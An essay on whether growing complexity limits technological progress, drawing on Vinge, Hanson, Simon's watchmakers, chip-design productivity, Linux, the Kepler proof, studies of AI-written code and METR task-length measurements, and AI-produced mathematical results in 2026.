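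Godfrey and Tu found that the Linux kernel's growth was accelerating, which Lehman called an anomaly. Israeli and Feitelson later found that growth had become linear in the early 2000s, around the time the developers changed how they released new versions. An increase from 2 million to 40 million lines over 25 years averages about 1.5 million lines a year. That would have been a 75% increase in 2000 but is less than 4% today, so whether the kernel's growth has slowed depends on whether one measures it in lines or percentages, as with wheat yields.

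Although more lines of code do not necessarily make a better program, developers have added support for new processors and devices as the Linux kernel has grown. Israeli and Feitelson also found that the kernel's score on a standard maintainability index was rising.

Well over half of the kernel's code consists of drivers, each of which operates a particular kind of device. A driver has to work with the core of the kernel but rarely with other drivers, so a thousand drivers add about a thousand connections, far fewer than the half a million possible pairs of drivers. *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that developers also refactor the kernel continuously and heavily, reorganising its code without changing what it does.

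Linux shows that thousands of people can keep a very large program in order if they work at it. Linux's example is weaker evidence about programs whose parts all depend on one another. Adding drivers to Linux is a little like adding memory to a chip, which Vinge thought could continue after other progress had stopped.

### Do people understand the code that AI writes?

The AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions at its developer, Anthropic, in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter, the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times its 2024 level. At that rate, an engineer contributes about as much code in a week as in a working year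 in 2024, which is too much for anyone to study closely.

Experiments suggest that people understand code less well when AI writes it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When they later had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the students who had used the chatbot, despite starting with better code.

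In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers looked for errors that the researchers had planted in their code. On average they were 20% faster and found 11% more errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with AI. Those who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

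How people use AI coding tools seems to affect how well they understand the code. Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025) found in *Faster but Not Wiser* that the AI assistant GitHub Copilot helped people change existing code without helping them understand it. After writing, the participants who understood the code best went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as those who understood it least.

All three experiments used small tasks, and the first two used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so people don't need to step in as often, but they also have less reason to read the code.

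### Is AI-written code harder to maintain?

A lack of understanding might not matter if the code were easy to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. A second group then extended the results without AI, and found the AI-assisted code no harder to work with. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before agents that write most of the code became common.

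The results for agents are less reassuring. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. The paper estimates that these increases then slowed the projects down.

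This is the best evidence that AI can cause what Vinge feared, a buildup of complexity that holds back further work. But the projects lost only their extra speed and did not stop. Most had also adopted the tool between August 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much less capable.

Agents also seem to repeat code that already exists. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely new functions resembled ones already in the program. Changes by agents scored 0.29 on average, compared with 0.15 for changes by people. These figures come from a single project. Duplicates make upkeep harder because a developer may fix a bug in one copy and miss the others. Even so, human reviewers' comments on the agents' changes were, if anything, less negative than their comments on people's changes.

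*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 300,000 changes that AI tools had made to public projects and found 484,366 new problems. Of these, 89% were problems of style or structure that make code harder to maintain. Of the problems the study could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The study covered only changes made by AI, so it cannot show whether people would have done better.

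In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared 508 files written by AI agents with 508 written by people in the same 100 projects. The agents' files received about half as many changes in the first month, and over the whole study a smaller share of the changes to them were bug fixes (12% compared with 17%). The agents' files may have been more reliable, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also have avoided files they found hard to understand, or that some of the files may have seen little use. People made 83% of the later changes to the agents' files, so at the time people were doing most of the maintenance on code that AI had written.

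If coding agents can maintain code themselves, people may not need to understand it. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of real projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from their own earlier work. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work.

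The difference came mainly from earlier mistakes. In two-thirds of the cases where agents built on their own work, that work already failed some of the earlier tests, which the agents never saw. When it passed them all and had not already completed the next task, agents did about as well as they did with the developers' code. The agents' earlier work therefore caused problems more because it contained errors than because it was unmanageable, and better testing should catch many of those errors. But half the projects had fewer than 1,800 lines, and three changes are too few to show what happens after thousands of changes.

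A rule of thumb from Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) helps explain why faster coding may not raise the limit by much. Brooks allowed a third of a project's time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, the project would finish only 1.2 times as fast. AI can plan and test too, so the real gain may be much larger, but it depends on the slowest step. For the projects that adopted Cursor early, He and colleagues identify quality checks as a major bottleneck.

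### More security flaws found than fixed

By mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might exploit) recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI.

AI could raise the number of known software flaws by writing flawed code or by finding existing flaws. Microsoft's experience suggests that detection is the main reason for the increase. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026), the company fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and it credits language models for the high number. Microsoft is unlikely to have introduced that many flaws in a few weeks, so most were probably there already.

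Better detection does not make the increase in recorded flaws harmless. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of them, so the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. If the additional flaws were all trivial, the share should have fallen.

Repairs are also falling behind. Anthropic publishes a list of software flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 that were marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4% were marked as fixed, though some of the others may have been reported only recently.

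The backlog of unfixed flaws could mean that people are losing control of software, or that they are discovering how little control they had before. The age of the flawed code would help show which. If most of the flaws are in code from before 2025, AI is uncovering old mistakes, and developers should eventually finish fixing them. If most are in newer code, developers and their AI tools may be adding flaws faster than they remove them.

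### Which of Vinge's symptoms have appeared?

Software bloat has appeared, at least in the duplicated code that agents write and the added complexity of projects that use them. But Vinge also expected software near a Singularity to waste far more resources than even the most wasteful programmers of 2005 did, so bloat is compatible with both of his futures.

Software projects had already failed on an enormous scale before Vinge gave his talks, and the FAA's Advanced Automation System is one of the clearest examples. But there is no sign of a limit on the size of successful projects. The FAA eventually replaced its systems, and Linux is about twenty times as large as it was in 2000.

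Vinge's warning about automatic systems has partly come true. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. One error affected many machines at once, as he had feared. But most of the computers were working again within about a week, and people kept using automatic updates.

The collapse in demand for better hardware that Vinge described has not happened. Instead, developers learned to use additional computing power to make better software by training neural networks. The program that trains a network can be fairly short, and the same method keeps giving better results on more hardware. This removes the main reason he gave for expecting software problems to stop progress in chips.

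Vinge thought software creation would remain a branch of engineering if no Singularity was coming, but this description no longer fits the field well. As he expected near a Singularity, developers now train the most capable AI systems instead of programming their abilities step by step. They can also ask these systems to write other programs. Much of what the systems produce is still ordinary code, though, which people or AI systems have to maintain.

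## Can better tools and organisation raise the limit?

Vinge argued that only a greater-than-human intelligence can carry progress past the complexity limit. Robin Hanson replied in 1998 that humanity as a whole has no such limit, because groups already understand things that none of their members understands and manage systems that no single person could. He therefore saw no reason why individual limits would halt progress.

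Hanson is right about groups, but they may still have a limit. A hundred people can lift a heavier stone than one person can, but some stones are too heavy even for a hundred. In the same exchange, Vinge predicted that without superintelligence, progress would level off even in a society that could build things molecule by molecule, because its tools, like its design problems, would become too complex.

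### Using things that nobody fully understands

In *Singularity, Schmingularity*, the programmer Ian Lance Taylor illustrates the division of labour with a child's plastic swimming pool. Some people extracted the oil, others shaped the plastic, and others shipped the pool or built the cash register used to sell it. Each knew their own step well but knew almost nothing about the others. Taylor writes that a modern Leonardo da Vinci could perhaps learn every step behind the pool, but not also every step behind the clothes, cosmetics and electronics in the same shop.

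Taylor could buy the pool without knowing any of this because the shop hid the details from him. Programmers call this abstraction, which means using something with only a simple account of what it does, without knowing how it works inside. Abstraction reduces how much people have to learn, as long as the simple account is right about everything that matters to them. Taylor thinks it nearly always is. Project Syndicate's *Escaping the Global Complexity Trap* also starts from the fact that nobody understands the modern world in detail, but treats it as a danger.

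Modular design lets the people who build a system change one part without redoing the others, because most interactions happen inside the parts and few happen between them. A system can have a simple control panel even when its internal parts depend heavily on one another, so abstraction does not guarantee modularity.

People don't have to remember knowledge that is written down, but they still have to find it. The mathematician Thomas Hales led a project that wrote out a very long proof for a computer to check. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024), he recalls that much of the writing time went on searching for theorems that somebody had already proved. The project had a good search tool, and he recorded about ten thousand of his own searches.

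Intelligence amplification goes further, because the machine does part of the mental work. In a modest example, an engineer describes what a circuit should do, and software computes where the components go.

### Simon's two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and helped found artificial intelligence, explained the value of modular design with a story about two watchmakers. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the small assembly he is working on.

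Suppose each step has a 1% chance of interruption. Tempus must complete 1,000 steps in a row, so he finishes a watch in about 43 of every million attempts (0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.000043). Hora finishes a ten-step assembly about 90% of the time, but he has to make 111 of them for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself).

To find how long each man takes, let *E*(*n*) be the average number of steps needed to join *n* parts, and *p* the chance of interruption. He must first join *n* − 1 parts and then attempt one more step, which sends him back to the start with probability *p*. So *E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + *pE*(*n*), which leads to

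*E*(*n*) = ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p*

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in each assembly | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average steps per finished assembly | 2,316,000 | 10.6 |
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Average steps per watch | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |

Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. At a minute per step, Hora needs two and a half working days and Tempus needs about nineteen years. Simon calculated a ratio of 4,000 because he simplified the calculation by counting only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them run to the full ten.

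The difference grows with the size of the product. A watch of 2,000 parts would take Hora about twice as long as before, but Tempus more than 20,000 times as long. Hora also doesn't need to find the ideal way to divide the watch. If he built the original watch from ten sub-assemblies of a hundred parts each, he would need about 1,740 steps, only 50% more than before.

Modular design helps with invention too. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who can only test whole combinations has to try fifty billion billion of them on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500 tries. In the same way, engineers who can test parts separately don't have to get everything right at once.

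The parts need not be completely independent. Simon describes a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Over several days, the rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. He calls such systems nearly decomposable and argues that they are common in nature and society.

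The story leaves out the hardest part of Hora's work, which was designing a watch that could be built from stable pieces. Whether people can divide a technology this way depends on the technology.

### How chip designers caught up

Chip makers faced this problem in the 1990s, when factories could fit more transistors on a chip than engineers had time to design. In *Engines of Progress*, Spencer and Seitz (1997) estimated that chip complexity was growing by about 60% a year and each designer's output by about 20%. At those rates, the number of designers per chip has to rise by a third every year. If a chip took 100 designers in 1995, its successor in 2005 would have taken almost 1,800.

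The industry called this the design productivity gap, and over the next decade it closed much of it. According to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009), a forecast that chip companies wrote together, one designer could complete about 4,000 logic gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million in 2009. (A logic gate is a small circuit, here of about four transistors.) Output per designer therefore rose 300-fold, or about 35% a year, roughly as fast as the density of chips. The roadmap estimates the effect of each improvement, and multiplying related ones together shows where the gain came from:

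| Improvement | Multiplied output by |
|---|---|
| Reusing finished blocks of circuitry | 18 |
| Software that lays out and checks circuits | 3.1 |
| Building chips from many identical processors | 2.0 |
| Letting one engineer take a block through every step | 1.6 |
| Describing designs at a more abstract level | 1.6 |

Modular design helped far more than any other improvement. Output also rose with less division of labour, when a single engineer did work that several people had previously passed from one to another.

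For a typical chip in a portable device, the roadmap puts the cost of hardware design in 2009 at $15.7 million. Without the improvements made since 1993, it would have been about $1.8 billion, and probably nobody would have designed the chip.

These figures somewhat overstate the gain in designers' output because they count copied gates as designed ones. The measurements are also rough. A Japanese industry group's estimate of output in 1999 was at least six times the roadmap's. Still, engineers designed far more complex chips without a matching rise in their number and without the help of a superhuman mind.

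Chip density has grown more slowly since 2008. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* attributes this to problems with printing and manufacturing smaller features, so the slowdown is not good evidence that designers had reached a limit.

Verification, the work of checking that a design behaves correctly, has been harder to speed up. An engineer who reuses a block saves the work of designing it but still has to test it with the blocks around it. Ten features that can each be on or off have about a thousand combinations, and twenty have about a million. In *Trends in Functional Verification*, Foster (2017) found that demand for verification engineers was growing about three times as fast as demand for designers. In *Out of the Verification Crisis* (Foster, 2021), he agrees that automation and reuse averted the design crisis but argues that they will not be enough for verification.

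Recent results support him. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026), only 5% of participants working on chips of this kind said the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification takes about half of project time, and Siemens EDA reports that problems increasingly come from interactions between hardware, software, power and security, not only from isolated mistakes.

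Siemens sells verification tools, and the survey cannot establish a cause. Many participants were designing processors for AI, so their projects may have been more ambitious. A team whose first version fails also tries again rather than ending the project. But the survey suggests that improving one step can leave another as the bottleneck.

### A proof too long for its referees

Mathematicians met a complexity limit in 1998, when Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than about 74% of space. The proof combined a long text with large computer calculations. A journal gave it to twelve referees, who worked on it for years until, as Hales puts it, they became exhausted and quit. They were "99% certain" it was sound but could not verify all the calculations, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's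 conjecture on sphere packing*. The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete approval.

Hales responded with a project to have computers check every step, described in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017). A proof checker accepts a statement only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The project's main checker has ten basic rules and three axioms. Its core is a few hundred lines of code, and everything else in the system has to pass through it. A mathematician can therefore trust the result after examining the core and the statement of the theorem, without reading the half a million lines in between.

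Hales had expected the project to take 20 years, but it ended in August 2014, after eleven. The participants' combined work came to about 20 years, and one part of the checking took 5,000 hours of processor time. People had verified a proof that referees had been unable to verify, well before AI systems began to write proofs.

A new idea helped as much as the software. The text Hales was preparing grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a different way to divide up space, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer.

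But the proof checker moved most of the work from the referees to the authors, who had to write out every step. This took twenty years of labour for one theorem, and few proofs would have justified that much. The proof also needed upkeep, because somebody had to update it when a colleague reorganised one of the libraries it relied on.

### Does coordination use up the gain?

Larger groups know more, but their members spend more time dealing with one another. Brooks, the IBM manager, warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because someone has to train them and everyone has more colleagues to consult. In the earlier example with fifty-year careers, a hundred specialists who all had to deal with one another could reach at most 500 units of knowledge, the same limit as one person.

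In the same illustration, the ceiling changes greatly, to about 45,000 units, if the specialists organise themselves as Hora organised his watches. They form ten groups of ten, and each person deals only with the nine others in the group, except for one representative per group, who also deals with the nine other representatives. Simon observed that real organisations already work roughly like this, with most people communicating regularly with only a few others.

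This works only if the groups' tasks are nearly independent. Formal proofs suit it unusually well. Hales explains that the project had a list of statements to prove, and that any valid proof of one was a step forward, whoever wrote it. Teams in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh could therefore work separately, but they still ended up with three libraries for handling lists, with subtle differences that somebody had to reconcile.

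The effort of coordinating people is therefore a serious objection to the claim that humanity has no limit, but it does not set a fixed limit, because its effect depends on how well people can divide the work.

### When parts interact in ways nobody planned

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents, however careful their operators are, because several small failures will eventually combine into a large one. The parts of these systems affect one another in unexpected ways. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that trouble spreads quickly and people have little time to stop it.

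His leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The light was an abstraction that was usually accurate enough.

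Perrow doubted that better organisation could solve the problem. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and one organisation has difficulty providing both. Extra safety devices can also make matters worse, because each may interact unexpectedly with the other parts.

Taylor sees something similar in the financial crisis. In *Complexity* (2008), he points out that some firms valued complicated investments with models based on a past in which house prices had never fallen across the whole United States at once. He suggests that people would have questioned that assumption in a simple investment but let it pass in a complicated one. One of his readers replied that managers had good reason to take the risk, since they could keep their pay even if the firm failed. If so, the cause was bad incentives more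 than complexity.

Perrow's argument is about safety, and a dangerous technology can still improve. Airliners are complex and leave pilots little time in an emergency, yet flying has become much safer since 1984, while traffic has grown several times. Accidents would stop progress only if they led people to give up a technology, as Perrow recommended for nuclear power, or made them too afraid of unexpected interactions to change it.

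### The complexity ratchet

Better tools may also encourage people to build more complicated things, an effect the software engineer Vivek Haldar describes in *The Complexity Ratchet*. He argues that spreadsheets made complicated finance so easy that the world needed more accountants to keep track of it, although people had expected spreadsheets to wipe out accounting. He guesses that the number of accountants rose ten or a hundred times, but gives no data. He also doubts that legislators would write bills thousands of pages long without word processors.

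Chip design has a better-documented example. As hardware became cheaper to design, companies put more processors on each chip, which needed more software. For the portable device in the ITRS roadmap, software design had cost more than hardware design since 2007, and in 2009 it made up $29.6 million of the $45.3 million total.

If a tool halves the effort of handling each part and people respond by using twice as many parts, they are as busy as before but have a more capable technology. The ratchet alone therefore produces a plateau only if the added complexity brings no benefit, as when two companies hire ever more lawyers to outdo each other. The roadmap mentions a saying in consumer electronics that transistor counts grow exponentially while the value of the product grows only linearly. This has the same form as Murphy's counterpoint and also describes a slowdown.

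Haldar points out that the ratchet does not operate everywhere. Farming became far more productive, but people can eat only so much, so the number of farmers fell. He sees no such limit on the complexity of finance or law.

### How fast do tools have to improve?

The dispute between Hanson and Vinge is therefore about whether tools and organisation can reduce the effort of handling complexity at least as fast as complexity grows. For chips, the ITRS roadmap states that designers' output has to more than double with each generation of technology, or design costs will rise exponentially.

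Suppose that complexity grows by a share *g* each year, and that better tools and organisation raise the amount each person can handle by a share *h*. The number of people needed is then multiplied every year by

(1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)

If *g* is 10% and the work occupies a tenth of the available people today, the outcome depends heavily on *h*:

| Yearly gain from tools (*h*) | When the work occupies everyone |
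|---|---|
| 5% | after about 50 years |
| 9% | after about 250 years |
| 10% or more | never |

A growing workforce would postpone these dates. The slowest step matters most, so chip designers could meet the condition for layout and still fail to meet it for verification.

Progress can continue even if the condition is not met. If people run short of time, they can add complexity more slowly. As long as *h* stays above zero, each year's better tools free some of their time, which they can use to improve the technology further. Progress then slows to roughly the pace at which the tools improve.

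In this calculation, complexity causes a plateau only if the tools stop improving, as Vinge predicted they would in his exchange with Hanson. Chip design showed no sign of this between 1990 and 2009. The cost of design software per engineer roughly doubled at most, while each engineer's output rose 300-fold, so making better tools took less time than they saved.

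## What has AI done to the limit so far?

In Vinge's argument, only a greater-than-human intelligence could get past the complexity limit, and in 2003 he worried that people might reach the limit before they could build one. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a more specific reason to expect this, arguing that people would first have to understand how thinking works and that this was getting harder. Without that understanding, engineers have since built machines that complete days of skilled work and prove famous theorems. But AI has sped up how fast results are produced much more than how fast people can understand, test and use them.

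### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity by 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because somebody would also have to write software that thinks. Without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, they wrote, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

They expected the complexity brake to slow this understanding, because scientists who go deeper need increasingly specialised knowledge and complicated theories. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

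AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. The article treats all three as unlikely by 2045. Copying the brain would still require theory, because a copyist has to know how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts the example of a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. Allen and Greaves thought AI research was advancing too slowly to build the software from scratch and was subject to the same complexity brake.

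Kurzweil answered within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that his critics had cited only a 2001 essay of his and had not dealt with the arguments in his book. His main reply about complexity was that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because it has to fit in the genome. The genome holds about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed, and only about half of that concerns the brain. Many computer programs are longer. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, which learning then adjusts.

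This limits the length of the brain's recipe, but a short recipe can still be hard to understand. A few lines of code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running the code.

The writer Lincoln Cannon rejected the premise, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people could build a thinking machine by scanning a brain in enough detail and running the model on a computer, even if they never learned why it worked.

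### Training instead of theory

The third way, building from scratch, is the one that worked, and it needed far less theory than Allen and Greaves expected. The developers of today's leading AI systems did not write down rules for thinking. They trained neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Adjustable numbers called weights control the result, and training changes them to reduce the network's errors. If *w* is a weight, *L* measures the error and *η* is a small step size, each round of training replaces *w* with

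*w* − *η* d*L*/d*w*

For example, a network might have a single weight, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the weight should be 3, but it starts at 1. With an error of (2*w* − 6)² and a step size of 0.05, the first round of training moves the weight to 1.8, the second to 2.28, and later rounds bring it closer to 3. The developer supplied an example and a way to measure errors but didn't have to work out the rule "multiply by three".

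A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and developers adjust them in essentially the same way. They first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Later they give it problems, many in mathematics and programming, and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. The network learns grammar and logic because they reduce its errors, though the training rule contains nothing about either.

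People therefore don't need to understand intelligence before they can build it. Allen and Greaves may still be right that brain research gets harder as it goes deeper, and 2045 is almost twenty years away. But slow progress in brain science won't slow AI down if AI doesn't depend on it. Cannon was right that people could do without that understanding, although he expected the shortcut to be a brain scanner.

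Vinge came closer in his 2005 slides, where he forecast that people would train or teach their software. He also asked whether anyone should trust such software with life-critical work.

His question points to a drawback of this method. Developers can look up every weight in a network, but they generally cannot say how the weights produce a particular answer. Researchers have traced how networks carry out some tasks, and for the rest they rely on testing, which gives weaker assurance than a theory would. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that it fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million tests without a failure, and even these would provide little evidence about situations unlike the ones tested.

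### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of tasks. It gives the same tasks to AI models and to skilled people and records how long the people take. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. If *t* is how long a task takes a person, *h* is the horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls off with length, the chance of success is

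1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, this is one half. The horizon for reliable work is shorter. With *b* = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people less than 7 hours.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase every year. METR reported in January 2026 that the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, or a little more than a threefold increase every year. If AI were close to a complexity limit of its own, one would expect the doubling time to get longer.

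The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a higher figure for recent models of about a working week, which is well within that range.

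A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes recent progress more impressive, because the models have advanced just as fast through the harder range.

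A larger gap appears when people use AI in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's scale with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from a general index of ability, so the ratios are rough, but only a very large error in that step could close the gap.

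METR's results suggest one reason for this. Some of the new tasks call for judgement and have no answer that a program can check. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a network on thousands of programming problems because a computer marks the answers instantly. It is harder to train one to choose a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

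### Proofs that people had failed to find

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check every step. In autumn 2026 it settled several problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

The oldest is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, which describes how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026.

In the same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of more than two billion billion products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant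 in only a few thousand steps. Computer scientists had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the proofs confirm it.

The third result is about the work needed to multiply two large tables of numbers, or matrices. For matrices with *n* rows, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^*ω*, and researchers had spent decades trying to lower *ω*:

| Method | *ω* | Doubling the rows multiplies the work by |
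|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 8.0 |
| Best before 2026 | about 2.37 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI's method | 2.25 | 4.8 |
| What many researchers expected to be possible | 2 | 4.0 |

OpenAI published the faster method in October 2026. In November it added an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (November 2026). The exponent has therefore reached a permanent plateau, but this plateau is a mathematical limit that would hold for any intelligence.

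These results show that the people and tools now available can advance mathematics where it had been stuck. They also count against Gunther Stent's worry that the human brain might not be equipped for the mathematics of the future, at least as a reason for progress to stop. It is less clear that complexity was what had been holding mathematicians back. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, another question that had been open for decades, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Specialists can read a paper that short, so their difficulty had been finding the idea.

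### What do people understand afterwards?

When a person proves a theorem, at least one person usually understands the proof. With AI, producing a result, understanding it and using it no longer always happen together.

Computers now do much of the checking. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a proof checker like the one in Hales's project, and AI can now write out proofs for a checker, work that took his team years. Once a mathematician has confirmed that the formal statement means what it should, a successful check guarantees that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show why the proof works or where else its ideas might be useful.

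People have quickly come to understand some of the results. Outside researchers have re-proved OpenAI's faster method for matrices. Another AI proof, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, appeared in early November, and Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had already understood it. These are famous problems, though, so experts had good reason to put other work aside. They may take much longer to get to the proof of a less famous theorem.

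A lower exponent does not necessarily make a method useful in practice. With 10,000 rows, *n*^2.25 is a thousandth of *n*³, but the exponent leaves out a constant multiplier. In the earlier record-holding methods, this multiplier was so large that nobody used them in practice.

### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of this separation. The committee for the 2027 meeting writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

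The committee also feared being swamped. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Another conference in the field had just seen an increase of 66%, and a large machine learning conference had gone from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. For 2027, the committee decided on these rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and submissions are public.
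- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but they have to disclose it.

STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that all authors must be human, so Anthropic could not have submitted its five-page paper as it stands, because its model Claude signed it. The video should last 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides but require them to give the talk themselves, and a reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A correct proof of an important theorem could therefore be rejected because none of its authors can explain it.

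In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thinks the video will test whether an author understands the paper and make it more trouble to generate papers with a few prompts. He also worries that it will disadvantage non-native English speakers.

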